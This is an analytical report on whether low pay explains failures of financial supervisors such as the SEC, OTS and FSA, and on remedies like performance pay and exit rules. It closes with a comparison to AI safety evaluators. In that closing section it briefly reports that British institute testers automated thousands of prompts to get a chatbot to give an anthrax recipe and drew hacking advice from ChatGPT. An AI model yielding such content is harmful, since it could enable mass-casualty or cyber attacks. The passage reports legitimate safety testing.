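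Money may have mattered here through the agency's revenue rather than its salaries. Fees from the thrifts it supervised funded the OTS. Washington Mutual was the largest of those thrifts, and a thrift could leave the agency's supervision by changing its charter. The subcommittee thought conflicts of interest might have made the agency less willing to act. Raising examiners' pay would not have removed that conflict, and could have made the agency more worried about losing a large payer.

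### Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones, until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints to the agency since 1992, followed by three examinations and two investigations (Kotz 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). This is the strongest evidence for Philippon and Reshef's claim, because the staff had the evidence of fraud and did not understand it.

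The most detailed complaint reached the SEC in several versions. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including returns that were too steady to be real and more options trading than the market could have supplied. According to Kotz, the relatively inexperienced enforcement staff did not appreciate the analysis and were sceptical of it almost immediately. They spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

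The examiners who looked at Madoff in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. A supervisor explained, "that was the area of expertise for my crew", according to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a summary by the American law firm Cooley. Some teams consisted entirely of lawyers with little experience of share and options trading. An agency that could attract former options traders might have noticed sooner that Madoff's trades were impossible.

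Catching him did not require that much expertise, however. The crucial step was to ask an independent party whether the trades had taken place, and the SEC's staff came close several times:

| Inquiry | What the staff did | Where they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Sought records held by the central securities depository | Got them from Madoff, not from the depository |
| First examination of 2004–2005 | Drafted a request for independent trading data | Did not send it, because the data would take too long to review |
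| Second examination of 2004–2005 | Asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades | Did not follow up when it reported no activity |
| Later enforcement investigation | Asked whether Madoff held options on a certain date | Took no further steps when told that he held none |

An expert who worked for Kotz concluded that the unsent request would have produced enough information to reveal the fraud. The staff seem to have lacked experience and persistence more than rare talent. It doesn't take great mathematical ability to send a letter, or to question why Madoff had no trades on record when he claimed to trade billions of dollars' worth of shares. But an experienced investigator would probably have known that this check mattered more than anything Madoff said.

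Several private firms looked into Madoff before investing and decided against it because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed, even though they had no power to demand documents. Their staff presumably earned more than the SEC's. But many well-paid professionals did invest with Madoff, and some investors were reassured because the SEC had examined him. The firms that stayed away also had their own or their clients' money at stake, whereas an SEC examiner lost nothing by closing a case too early.

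The timing is also evidence against low pay as the cause. The SEC made a similar mistake in 1992, when its staff were on the General Schedule, and again from 2004 onwards, two years after Congress let it pay more. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) describes the 1992 team, too, as relatively inexperienced. Two years may be too short for higher salaries to produce seasoned examiners, so this comparison doesn't rule out low pay as a cause.

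The agency's organisation made matters worse. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until he told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. Kotz found no evidence that family ties, money or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work.

### Northern Rock and RBS

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets rather than mainly on deposits. When those markets froze in August 2007, it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The government nationalised it in February 2008. Anyone who read its accounts could have seen how fast it had grown and where it got its money.

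*The Supervision of Northern Rock: A Lessons Learned Review* (2008), by the FSA's internal auditors, found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model as markets changed, and that the FSA's own managers had not checked the supervisors' work. Too few people supervised the bank, and turnover among them was high. Responsibility for it passed between three heads of department in less than three years. The FSA had also lengthened the period between full assessments to three years and had not given the bank a formal programme for reducing its risks.

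High turnover is a well-known effect of low pay, so this case fits one of the weaker claims. But some of the turnover came from internal reorganisation, which moved the bank between departments. The auditors also found that the FSA had supervised Northern Rock less closely than similar firms. All the FSA's supervisors worked under the same pay arrangements, so pay cannot explain the difference.

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a far larger failure. In 2008 and 2009 the British government put about £45 billion of capital into it. RBS had too little capital, depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and had led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007, as the crisis was beginning. The FSA's board published its own account, *The Failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, in 2011.

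A core team of about half a dozen people supervised one of the biggest banks in the world. Following the FSA's priorities, they gave too little attention to the bank's capital, liquidity and asset quality, and more to how it treated customers and organised itself. They also relied too much on its managers' assurances. The FSA had no formal duty to approve the takeover, but could have used its powers over capital to discourage it. The board mainly blamed the FSA's approach to supervision and the international capital rules, rather than the team's members.

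A more expert team might have questioned the takeover or the bank's trading assets more closely. But the FSA raised its money from the firms it regulated and set its own salaries, so it could have hired more supervisors, or better-paid ones, if its leaders had wanted to and the government had supported them. The team had six people partly because of a belief that a bank's own managers and shareholders would control its risks.

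### The five cases compared

| Case | Pay regime | Funding | Legal powers | Undetected, or detected and not acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and Bear Stearns | Own pay scale since 2002 | Budget set by Congress | Voluntary programme, with disputed powers | Mostly detected, not acted on |
| SEC and Madoff | General Schedule in 1992, own scale from 2002 | Budget set by Congress | Could demand records and sue | Undetected, despite detailed warnings |
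| OTS and Washington Mutual | Own pay scale since 1989 | Fees from thrifts | Formal enforcement powers, unused | Detected, not acted on |
| FSA and Northern Rock | Own pay structure | Fees from regulated firms | Broad powers by law | Visible, but not followed up |
| FSA and RBS | Own pay structure | Fees from regulated firms | Broad powers, but no duty to approve the takeover | Partly detected, seriously underestimated |

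Only the Madoff case was clearly a failure to understand, and it did not involve a complex product. Credit derivatives and layered mortgage securities, the products people usually have in mind when they say regulators could not keep up, were important at Bear Stearns and RBS. At Bear Stearns, the SEC's staff understood enough to record the main dangers.

None of these inquiries was designed to test the effect of pay. Inspectors general usually compare what officials did with what the procedures required, so they tend to recommend better procedures. The 26 recommendations on Bear Stearns include filling vacant positions, and the draft recommendations on Madoff include more training and skills tests for applicants, but neither list mentions salaries. This omission is only weak evidence that salaries were adequate. Nobody counted the people who had turned down SEC jobs because of the pay, or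 asked whether they would have done better than the people the SEC hired.

### Did better-paid agencies do better?

A good test would compare agencies that supervised similar firms but paid very different salaries. The crisis does not provide such a comparison, because every agency in the table except the SEC in 1992 could already set its own pay, and pay comparability left little variation among the American agencies.

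The Federal Reserve is the closest thing to a comparison case, since its regional Reserve Banks set their own salaries outside the civil service. It was the principal regulator of both Citigroup, which survived 2008 only with government help, and JPMorgan, which was strong enough to buy Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual that year. The two banks fared very differently under the same supervisor, so much of what happened must have depended on the banks themselves. A handful of failures and rescues is therefore weak evidence of which agency had the better staff.

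The SEC's move to higher pay in 2002 also did not prevent bad supervision, since the programme that covered Bear Stearns began two years later. The SEC still paid far less than investment banks, so low pay could still be the cause. But this is hard to test, because no public agency in these cases paid as much as an investment bank.

### Rival explanations

Light-touch policy best explains the British cases. Before the crisis, ministers wanted the FSA to avoid burdening an industry that employed many people and paid a great deal of tax. Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, wrote in his foreword to the RBS report that tougher supervision at the time would have met complaints that it was damaging London's competitiveness. The small teams, the long intervals between assessments and the trust in bank managers all followed from this policy, which would have applied to better-paid supervisors too.

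American regulators followed the policy too. Wilmarth argues that they issued weak guidelines on risky mortgages, adopted capital rules that encouraged banks to hold more of these mortgages, and prevented states from acting against predatory lenders. He also says the industry strongly resisted when regulators tried to tighten supervision during the boom. If he is right, the examiners at Washington Mutual were trying to restrain lending that their own agencies' rules largely allowed.

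Voluntary jurisdiction is a plausible explanation for Bear Stearns, though Cox probably overstated it. A bank that left the programme would have lost its favourable capital treatment and needed another supervisor to satisfy the European rules, so leaving was costly, at least for a bank with a large European business. The threat of leaving may still have mattered, since some firms in the programme also owned thrifts and were partly supervised by the OTS. But voluntary jurisdiction cannot explain the failures in general, because the OTS and the FSA had compulsory powers and also failed.

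Dependence on fees also explains some of the failures better than others. It gave the OTS a reason to keep Washington Mutual happy, because the bank could move to another agency and take its fees with it. British banks paid fees too, but they could not switch to another British regulator. The SEC got its budget from Congress, and Madoff could not have reduced it by complaining.

Staff shortages appear in three of the five cases: Bear Stearns, Northern Rock and RBS. They are easy to confuse with low pay, but hiring more staff and raising salaries draw on the same budget. An agency with a fixed payroll that raises salaries by 25% must cut its staff by a fifth. That may be worthwhile for an agency with many weak examiners and a few complicated banks, but it might have made things worse for the SEC's programme, which could not complete an inspection in 18 months. The SEC would have needed a larger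 budget to both hire more people and pay them more.

Highly paid bankers made many of the same mistakes as supervisors. Their banks kept mortgage securities that later lost much of their value, and the directors of RBS approved the takeover that helped ruin the bank. This is good evidence that market salaries do not guarantee sound judgement. Expertise may still have helped supervisors, because their incentives were different from bankers'. A trader with an annual bonus may make a bet despite seeing that it will eventually fail, while an equally able supervisor, who gains nothing from the bet, might try to stop it.

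These explanations are also connected. A government that wants light supervision will usually give its regulator a small staff and little reason to hire expensive experts. Low pay may then be a result of the same policy that produced the failure. If so, raising pay without changing the policy would make little difference.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Two American bank failures in March 2023 offer a later test. Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, and depositors withdrew them within days after the bank announced a loss. The risk was much simpler than the risk in a mortgage derivative, and the bank had disclosed its bond losses in its accounts.

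Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). He concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little to make it fix the problems they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr connected this to a change in policy after 2018, when Congress and the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules for banks of this size.

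Silicon Valley Bank's failure closely resembled Washington Mutual's. In both cases, examiners wrote many findings, the agency acted slowly, and the bank failed before correcting the problems. The number of Federal Reserve supervisors had also fallen by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the assets of American banks grew by 37%. In his review of the failure, Barr did not name low pay as a main cause.

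Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (2023) mainly blamed the bank's managers, who had pursued fast growth without adequate control over liquidity. But the FDIC acknowledged that it could have acted sooner and more forcefully. It had struggled to staff the team that examined the bank. Since 2020, about 40% of the positions in the New York region's group for large banks had been vacant or filled by temporary assignment.

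This is better evidence for a staffing effect than anything in the inquiries from 2008. The FDIC had the legal powers and had created the jobs, but could not fill those jobs with permanent staff in the city where it faced the strongest competition from banks. Low pay is an obvious possible cause, but living costs, the pandemic and slow government hiring could also have contributed, and the vacancy rate alone is not enough to tell how much each mattered. A full team might not have saved the bank anyway, since the FDIC had already warned the bank's managers about some of the problems.

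### Examiners sidelined after complaints

More recent reporting concerns supervisors' willingness to act. In January 2026 Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report on Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Several unnamed people said that superiors sidelined some examiners or took them off their work after banks complained to Bowman. Some examiners took her policies to mean they should not be tough on banks. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, warned that staff would learn that pushing banks harder led to reprimands and missed promotions.

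If these reports are accurate, examiners' behaviour could change even if their pay and prospects in industry stayed the same. Higher salaries would not solve that problem, or the fear of speaking up that Beim's review found at the New York Fed. However, the reports rely on anonymous sources and do not say how many examiners were involved or whether the banks' complaints had merit.

Bowman argues instead that examiners spend too much time on paperwork and procedures and too little on the risks that can bring down a bank. Silicon Valley Bank's failure offers some support for this, since its supervisors had issued many findings without fully appreciating how exposed the bank was. Bowman considers Barr's review inadequate and has hired an outside consultant, Starling Trust Sciences, to conduct another. She also wants to cut the supervision division's staff by 30%, though so far the cut applies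 only to the Board in Washington, not the regional Reserve Banks. A smaller staff might find more of the important risks if it were better directed, but it could also struggle to keep up with fast-growing banks.

### Where pay plausibly mattered

The argument that low pay caused supervisory failures is strongest in the Madoff case. The SEC used inexperienced lawyers to investigate options trading, and higher salaries could have helped it hire or keep people who knew the market. But managers could also have assigned staff with the right experience, or required every team to confirm trades with an outside party. Either would have been cheaper than raising salaries across the agency.

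Pay may have contributed to turnover among the FSA supervisors responsible for Northern Rock, though nobody has measured how many left for better-paid jobs. The FSA's decision to examine the bank so rarely better explains the supervisory failure, because even a stable and expert team has to examine a bank to find its problems.

The FSA would have needed specialists to assess RBS's trading assets and the risks of the takeover, and such people were expensive to hire in London in 2007. Pay would therefore have been an obstacle if the FSA had tried to build a much stronger team. But its leaders did not want that kind of supervision, so the FSA hardly tested how much of an obstacle pay was.

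**Bear Stearns.** Low pay explains little of how the SEC supervised the bank. SEC staff identified the main risks, and more staff would have helped more than better-paid staff. Better-paid specialists might have devised a harsher scenario for the mortgage market, but they would still have had to persuade the SEC to impose it on a bank that had volunteered for supervision and met the agency's capital standard.

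**Washington Mutual** is the clearest case against the claim that regulators lacked the ability to keep up. OTS examiners found the problems years before the bank failed, and the agency had the power to act on them. Pay could have mattered only if senior officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. The inquiries produced much better evidence that officials deferred to the bank than that they did so for this reason.

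## What happened when regulators' pay was raised or their exits restricted?

The inquiries into failed banks could not isolate the effect of pay, because no agency changed its salaries while everything else stayed the same. Reforms to pay or exit rules come closer to an experiment, since they took effect on known dates and some records exist from before and after. But other things usually changed too, and researchers have measured staff retention much more often than the quality of supervision.

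### The SEC's raise in 2002

When Congress exempted the SEC from the General Schedule, the agency's employees received an average raise of 14.18%, according to FLRA's *Securities and Exchange Commission Washington, D.C. and National Treasury Employees Union*, the record of a dispute between the agency and its union. The SEC expected the new scale to reduce departures. But a raise of that size would narrow a two-to-one pay gap only to about 1.75 to one. The SEC told Congress in April 2002 that parity with the bank regulators did not and should not mean private-sector salaries.

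Congress authorized the SEC to raise pay before it funded the raises. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, estimated that full parity would cost another $76 million in the next fiscal year, and the administration had not budgeted for it, according to Government Executive's *Lawmaker offers to broker deal with OMB on SEC pay raises* (2002). In March 2002, GAO warned that the reform would bring little short-term relief without funding.

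In 2004 GAO repeated its earlier survey of the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners. They were significantly more satisfied with their pay and with flexible working, which the agency had also expanded. But they were less satisfied with their immediate supervisors and with managers' communication, and more dissatisfied with the new appraisal system. The raise seems to have fixed the complaint about pay without improving how the agency was run.

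The survey is weaker evidence on retention. To make the two surveys comparable, GAO left out 648 people hired in the previous three years, about 28% of the staff in these jobs. It therefore surveyed only people who had stayed through the heaviest departures, and nobody the higher salaries had attracted. Departures would probably have slowed anyway, because the stock-market boom had ended and private employers were hiring less. The government had also approved special pay rates for the same three professions in March 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*, so pay had begun to change before the reform.

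It is unknown whether better people applied after the SEC raised pay. Its later record does not suggest rapid improvement, since its failures over Madoff and Bear Stearns continued or began afterward.

### Performance pay

In 2002 the SEC also began tying raises to annual evaluations, instead of moving employees up the pay steps almost automatically as the General Schedule does. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) studies nine American financial regulators that made this change between 1981 and 2006. It follows about 30,000 employees from three years before each reform to three years after, and compares their departures with those of people in the same occupation at agencies that had not just switched.

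Performance pay increased voluntary departures by 43% to 57%. In the main estimate, about 3.4 more employees per hundred left each year. Almost all the increase came from people under 60, so retirement does not explain it. Departures peaked within two years and then declined, which suggests that part of the effect was a one-time response to the change.

These results concern how agencies distributed pay, not how much they paid. Chen and colleagues found that average pay did not change significantly across the reforms, but the spread between employees widened by about a quarter. The SEC raised salaries and introduced performance pay at the same time, and the combined estimate does not separate its departures from those at the other agencies. With so few agencies, one unusual case could also influence the result. But exits rose by about 40% after a similar 2004 reform for the government's senior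 executives, even though that reform raised the maximum they could earn.

Among those who stayed, the officials who wrote rules each worked on about 75% more new rulemaking documents. This estimate covers only the SEC, the FDIC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, because the names of rule-writers are available only from 2000. Part of the increase may be due to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in which Congress ordered the SEC to write many new rules about company accounts. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the rules were good.

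Chen and colleagues think that performance pay helped people leave by giving them more to show a private employer. Regulators who left after the reforms started on salaries 53% higher than those of comparable leavers from other agencies. This figure is approximate because the salary data come from a company that estimates pay from job titles, employers and locations. Among all leavers in the data, average pay rose from about $135,000 in government to $205,000 in the private sector. With bonuses, private pay was nearly $300,000, or 2.2 times government pay. This is close to Schwarcz's two-to-one ratio, but it includes only people who had found a private job they thought was worth leaving for.

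It is less clear whether the agencies lost their best staff. Productive regulators had better outside options, but departures also rose most among people who had done badly under the old system, which would have raised the average quality of the remaining staff. Chen and colleagues argue that those with a stronger commitment to public service tended to stay. For example, exits rose more among people hired during recessions, who may have joined because other jobs were scarce, than among people hired in better times, though the difference was only weakly significant.

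Performance pay also depends on evaluations that distinguish good work from bad. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) reviewed ten financial regulators and found that fewer than 3% of employees had been rated below satisfactory. The OTS had rated every employee fully successful or better. The SEC did not rate its senior officers in fiscal 2005 because it had no money for their bonuses. By 2020 the SEC had adopted a system with only two ratings, "accomplished performer" and "unacceptable". GAO estimated from a 2022 survey that 56% of SEC staff did not think the system distinguished meaningfully between good and poor performers.

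### The prospect of promotion

An agency can also motivate staff with the chance of promotion. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz 2021) tested this with the cases, salaries and ranks of all SEC enforcement lawyers between 2002 and 2017. The incentive depends on both the expected salary after promotion and the likelihood of promotion (Kalmenovitz 2019, an earlier draft). For example, a 20% chance of promotion to a job that pays $30,000 more is worth $6,000 a year in expected pay, and a lawyer can improve her chances by working harder.

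Lawyers with more to gain from promotion took part in more enforcement, especially against severe misconduct, and in tougher settlements. These lawyers may have worked in busier offices, so Kalmenovitz compared lawyers of the same rank in the same office. He also used salary changes caused by the SEC's move to a new pay system, which individual lawyers did not control.

This is the closest evidence that pay inside an agency affects the quality of its work. However, Drexel LeBow's *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, a summary of the study, notes that incentives also influenced which lawyers handled which cases. If managers gave the hardest cases to the lawyers who most wanted promotion, those lawyers would look tougher even if the agency brought no more cases. The higher fines and industry bans in their settlements are harder to explain this way, though severe cases tend to bring severe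 penalties. The result also doesn't carry over easily to bank examiners, because much of their work is private persuasion that a promotion committee may never see.

### Singapore and market-level pay

Singapore has gone furthest in raising salaries. Schwarcz reports that it pays its financial regulators at least as much as comparable private-sector workers, and cites the International Monetary Fund's view that this helped Singapore become a successful regional financial centre. But taxes, location or political stability can also make a financial centre successful, and a centre can attract banks without supervising them well. The evidence also doesn't compare Singapore with itself before it raised pay, or with a similar country that paid less.

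Schwarcz doubts that the United States could copy Singapore's policy even if politicians supported it. As long as finance is very profitable, firms could outbid any public raise that drew away people they wanted. Competing would also cost firms less than it would cost the agency. An agency with 4,000 staff would spend $400 million a year to raise everyone's pay by $100,000, but a bank that wanted 20 of them could match the raise for $2 million. Schwarcz suggests that Singapore's success may depend on the scale of its regulation or on other local conditions.

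The pay gap would also narrow if governments limited pay in finance. Schwarcz is sceptical of this too, because such limits usually apply to top executives, while regulators struggle to compete for the people below them.

### British pay and departures

Britain has raised regulators' pay more modestly. Average pay at the FSA reached £75,000 in the year to March 2013, up 24% in five years, according to a Reuters report published by Carrier Management. Annual staff turnover averaged 7.8% over those years. After the government split the agency in April 2013, annualised turnover was 12% at the FCA and 11% at the Prudential Regulation Authority. The raise did not prevent turnover from rising after the reorganisation, when banks and consultancies were hiring thousands of compliance staff to deal with new rules. Of the 39 permanent employees who left the Prudential Regulation Authority in its first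 five months, 13 cited better prospects and 12 cited personal reasons.

The FCA's 2022 pay overhaul scrapped discretionary bonuses and narrowed salary ranges, roughly the opposite of what American regulators had done. Departures again rose at first and then fell. One explanation is that any large change to pay upsets the people who did well under the old system, and some of them leave. If so, measurements in the first year or two exaggerate the lasting damage. However, City AM gives no departure rates, and many British employers were short of staff in 2022, so the FCA might have lost people even if it had left pay alone.

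Pay still scored lowest in the FCA's 2024 staff survey. Talent management scored second lowest, with 46% of staff favourable, up three points in a year. More than 70% were positive about job security, which banks often could not offer. Nobody has linked the overhaul to how well the FCA supervised firms.

### Rules for people who leave

Governments can limit what regulators do after leaving instead of paying them more to stay. American law mostly restricts whom former officials may contact, rather than where they may work. Former officials may not represent a private client in a matter they handled in office, and current officials must step aside from matters involving an employer with which they are negotiating a job, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. Senior officials also face a cooling-off period after they leave, which can bar them from taking certain industry jobs or contacting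 their old agency. For most of them, it lasts a year and restricts only contact with the agency, so a former SEC official can advise a bank immediately after leaving, as long as someone else contacts the SEC.

Bank examiners face a stricter rule. A senior examiner who has recently had continuing responsibility for a particular bank may not accept pay from it for a year after leaving the regulator. The rule covers the employer most likely to reward a favour, but leaves the examiner free to work for other banks.

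For most federal employees, a cooling-off period applies only if their salary is above a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll data on 22 million federal employees to test how much they cared about this restriction. If nobody cared, the number of employees should change smoothly as salaries pass the threshold, but the data showed a cluster of salaries just below it. An employee who gives up a $2,000 raise to stay under the threshold values an unrestricted exit at at least $2,000. The effect was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers, whose staff have the most to offer a regulated firm.

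Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found similar behaviour in Congress. A 2007 law barred staff who became lobbyists from contacting their former employers for a year if they had earned at least 75% of a member's salary. After it passed, staff tended to keep their pay below that level.

These findings are good evidence that people value their outside prospects while still in office. They do not show that the people below the threshold were lenient. Raising salaries also pushes more employees over the threshold, so a pay reform can unintentionally extend exit restrictions to them. Some of those employees may leave before the raise takes effect, or turn it down.

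### The price of closing the exit

Barring regulators from joining the firms they supervise removes a temptation to go easy on a future employer, but it also removes a reason to become a regulator. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) points out that talented people may avoid a government job if it limits what they can do next. A hypothetical graduate might compare fifteen years at a bank with five years at a regulator followed by ten at a bank, which would pay her more for what she had learned. Restricting that later move might be enough to put her off the regulator.

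| Career | Annual pay | Total over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bank throughout | $150,000 | $2.25 million |
| Regulator, then bank | $100,000 for 5 years, then $180,000 | $2.30 million |
| Regulator, then a year barred from banking, then bank | $100,000 for 6 years, then $180,000 | $2.22 million |

Without a ban, the graduate gains $50,000 by starting at the regulator. With a one-year ban, during which she earns $100,000 elsewhere, she loses $30,000 instead. The existing rules would cost most people much less, because they can start a new job immediately.

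Kalmenovitz and his co-authors estimated the effect of exit restrictions for the federal government. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, tightening the restrictions would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.14%. Removing them all would increase that supply by 0.07%, but leniency would rise by almost 3% and companies' compliance costs would fall by about $340 million a year. On these estimates, stricter rules seem worth the small loss of labour.

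The estimates come from a model rather than an actual change in the law, and they describe moderate changes across many agencies. We cannot infer from them what a lifetime ban, such as the one Bair proposed, would do to an agency that recruits in Manhattan. Even if the number of applicants fell only slightly, their ability could fall more if the people with the best outside prospects stayed away. Lower compliance costs also do not always indicate leniency, since some rules are wasteful.

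The prospect of an outside job also motivates effort, as the studies of SEC lawyers and Moody's analysts found. An agency that restricted exits would need to replace that incentive, and promotion is the obvious candidate, given Kalmenovitz's results. Narrow restrictions avoid much of the problem. An examiner who may join any bank except the one she supervises has much less to gain from doing that bank a favour, but she still benefits nearly as much from a reputation for good work.

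### Fees instead of government budgets

The authority to raise salaries is of limited use to an agency that cannot fund the raises. The SEC collects fees on securities trading and registrations, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend. As a result, the SEC had its own pay scale in 2002 without enough money to pay for it. The OCC and the FCA pay their staff from charges on the firms they supervise, so they can raise salaries without competing for public money.

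An agency funded by the firms it supervises may be lenient to keep them. This risk depends less on who pays than on whether firms can switch supervisors, as Washington Mutual could and British banks could not. A firm that cannot switch can still lobby the government to limit the charge, but it cannot punish a strict supervisor by moving to a lenient one.

The evidence on fee funding consists mainly of such cases. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether fees explained state examiners' leniency towards larger banks. Fees that no firm can escape seem the safest arrangement, but they protect the agency's budget from annual politics only if the government does not also control how many people the agency can hire.

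### Moving examiners between banks

Rotation, which assigns examiners to a different bank after a fixed period, is meant to reduce the familiarity that Kwak describes. It also makes favours less useful, because the next examiner may reverse them. In 2019 GAO told the OCC that it could do more to address the risk of capture in its supervision of large banks. In June 2026 GAO wrote to the FDIC to repeat its concern that the agency did not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, as Sanneh reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026).

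GAO's concern about a missing safeguard is not evidence that FDIC case managers have favoured any bank. The best evidence for rotation is still the alternation between state and federal examiners, but that shows the value of a second opinion from another agency with different incentives. A colleague from the same office, with the same training and boss, might be less likely to disagree.

Rotation also causes some of the same problems as high turnover. If an examiner needs a year to understand a large bank, one who moves every five years spends a fifth of their time learning, and one who moves every three years spends a third. Frequent changes in who was responsible for Northern Rock made its supervision worse. Agencies can limit these problems by moving one member of a team at a time.

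### Preparing for failure

Schwarcz also considers accepting the pay gap. He argues that if regulators will always understand less than the industry, prevention will sometimes fail however the rules are written. He and Iman Anabtawi, a law professor at UCLA, therefore propose supplementing preventive regulation with measures that limit the damage afterwards. Examples include deposit insurance and plans for winding up a failing bank, neither of which requires a supervisor to spot the mistake that brings the bank down.

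In March 2023 US authorities protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. This helped stop the panic from spreading after supervision had failed. But depositors who expect such protection have less reason to avoid reckless banks, which makes the next failure more likely. Limiting the damage from bank failures also reduces the need for able staff without removing it, because officials must still judge whether a bank's plan for its own failure would work. This approach suits only harms that someone can contain or compensate for after they begin.

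Schwarcz is less hopeful about other ways to live with the gap, such as standardising financial products or paying outside experts. He thinks they would probably be inefficient and could backfire.

### How the SEC lost 18% of its staff

The SEC lost 871 employees, about 18% of its workforce, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to a March 2026 GAO report. Turnover was 15% in fiscal 2000, when low pay was driving people out. The SEC has had its own pay scale for over twenty years, and before the recent losses the reform had seemed successful. By 2024 the agency had risen to fourth among 25 midsize agencies in a ranking of the best places to work in the federal government, up from 19th place in 2012.

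The departures had little to do with pay. The new administration ordered agencies to prepare for large staff cuts, and the SEC offered payments and early retirement to staff who left voluntarily. Between January and April, about 600 people left or went on paid leave through these offers and a government-wide resignation programme. The SEC dismissed nobody in response to the orders. Only 272 people, or 5.5% of the workforce, left in other ways, though some who took the incentives would probably have left anyway.

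The SEC could not easily replace the employees who left. It had stopped hiring at the start of fiscal 2024 because of its funding, more than a year before the president ordered a government-wide freeze. By January 2026 it had about 4,000 employees, fewer than its average in any year since 2014. It also lost a larger share of its staff than the government's biggest agencies, whose combined workforce fell by just over 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO.

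The cuts fell heavily on experienced staff, since people with 20 or more years at the agency were the most likely to take the incentives. The Division of Investment Management, which oversees funds and their advisers, lost 24% of its staff and reported gaps in its knowledge of rulemaking and of the main law on investment funds. Enforcement lost 18% and Examinations 14%. One supervisor told GAO that a manager had cut the team's target for reviewing company disclosures by 20%. However, GAO interviewed only 61 employees, and it said the changes could pose risks to the agency's work without saying that supervision had already suffered.

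The SEC also decided to have fewer senior officers relative to other staff, and it paused its leadership programme, partly because it was unsure what senior jobs would be available. If Kalmenovitz is right about promotion, these changes may weaken the incentive for those who remain, even if their salaries stay the same.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by the overall strength of the evidence about them, not by how well they worked.

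| Remedy | Effect on retention | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Performance pay and promotion | Performance pay increased departures, at least for a few years | More rules written; more enforcement and tougher settlements among lawyers with more to gain from promotion |
| Exit restrictions | Staff adjust their pay to avoid them; small estimated effect on labour supply | Less leniency, according to a model |
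| Higher pay | Greater satisfaction at the SEC; effect on departures uncertain | Not measured |
| Rotation | Not measured | A second agency's examiners gave tougher ratings; little evidence on rotation within one agency |
| Fee funding | Can pay for raises and more staff | Risk of deference where firms can switch regulator |
| Market-level pay, as in Singapore | Not measured | No controlled comparison |
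| Preparing for failure | Does not address it | Limits damage without improving supervision |

Higher pay ranks below two remedies that leave the average salary unchanged, because so little was measured after the reforms. GAO's 2004 survey and the study by Chen and colleagues both concentrated on people already at the agencies, so their results cannot show whether higher pay attracts better recruits. An agency that raised pay could investigate this fairly cheaply by recording who applied, who turned down an offer and where those people went instead.

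## How do AI safety institutes and evaluators compare with financial supervisors?

Bank supervisors have a legal right to demand a bank's records, but most bodies that test frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, have no such right and depend on the developers' consent. AI evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits or companies that are independent of the developer. They include the British and American institutes, the European Union's AI Office, and nonprofits such as METR.

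### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, works in much the same way as a bank examiner. Its staff try to find out what harm an AI model could help someone do. They tell the developer about the weaknesses they find, and the developer tries to fix them. In May 2026 The New York Times described four staff members asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

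AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, and the government gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. The New York Times put AISI's government backing at £360 million without giving a period. That is presumably a multi-year total, since it would last more than five years at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a trade association's summary of the Budget, gives the same sum, also without a period. The £360 million cannot include this money, because that figure was published five months earlier.

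The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has over 100 technical staff, while the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees. The SEC programme that supervised Bear Stearns had about 20 people for five investment banks. There are about as many frontier developers as there were banks, so AISI has perhaps five times as many people per firm. But AISI has to invent many of its tests and do its own research, whereas the SEC's staff could start from the banks' own risk reports.

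AISI has no regulatory power, whereas a bank cannot refuse an examination by its supervisor. AISI's researchers also do not receive information about how developers train their best models. In 10 Downing Street's statement of 1 December 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

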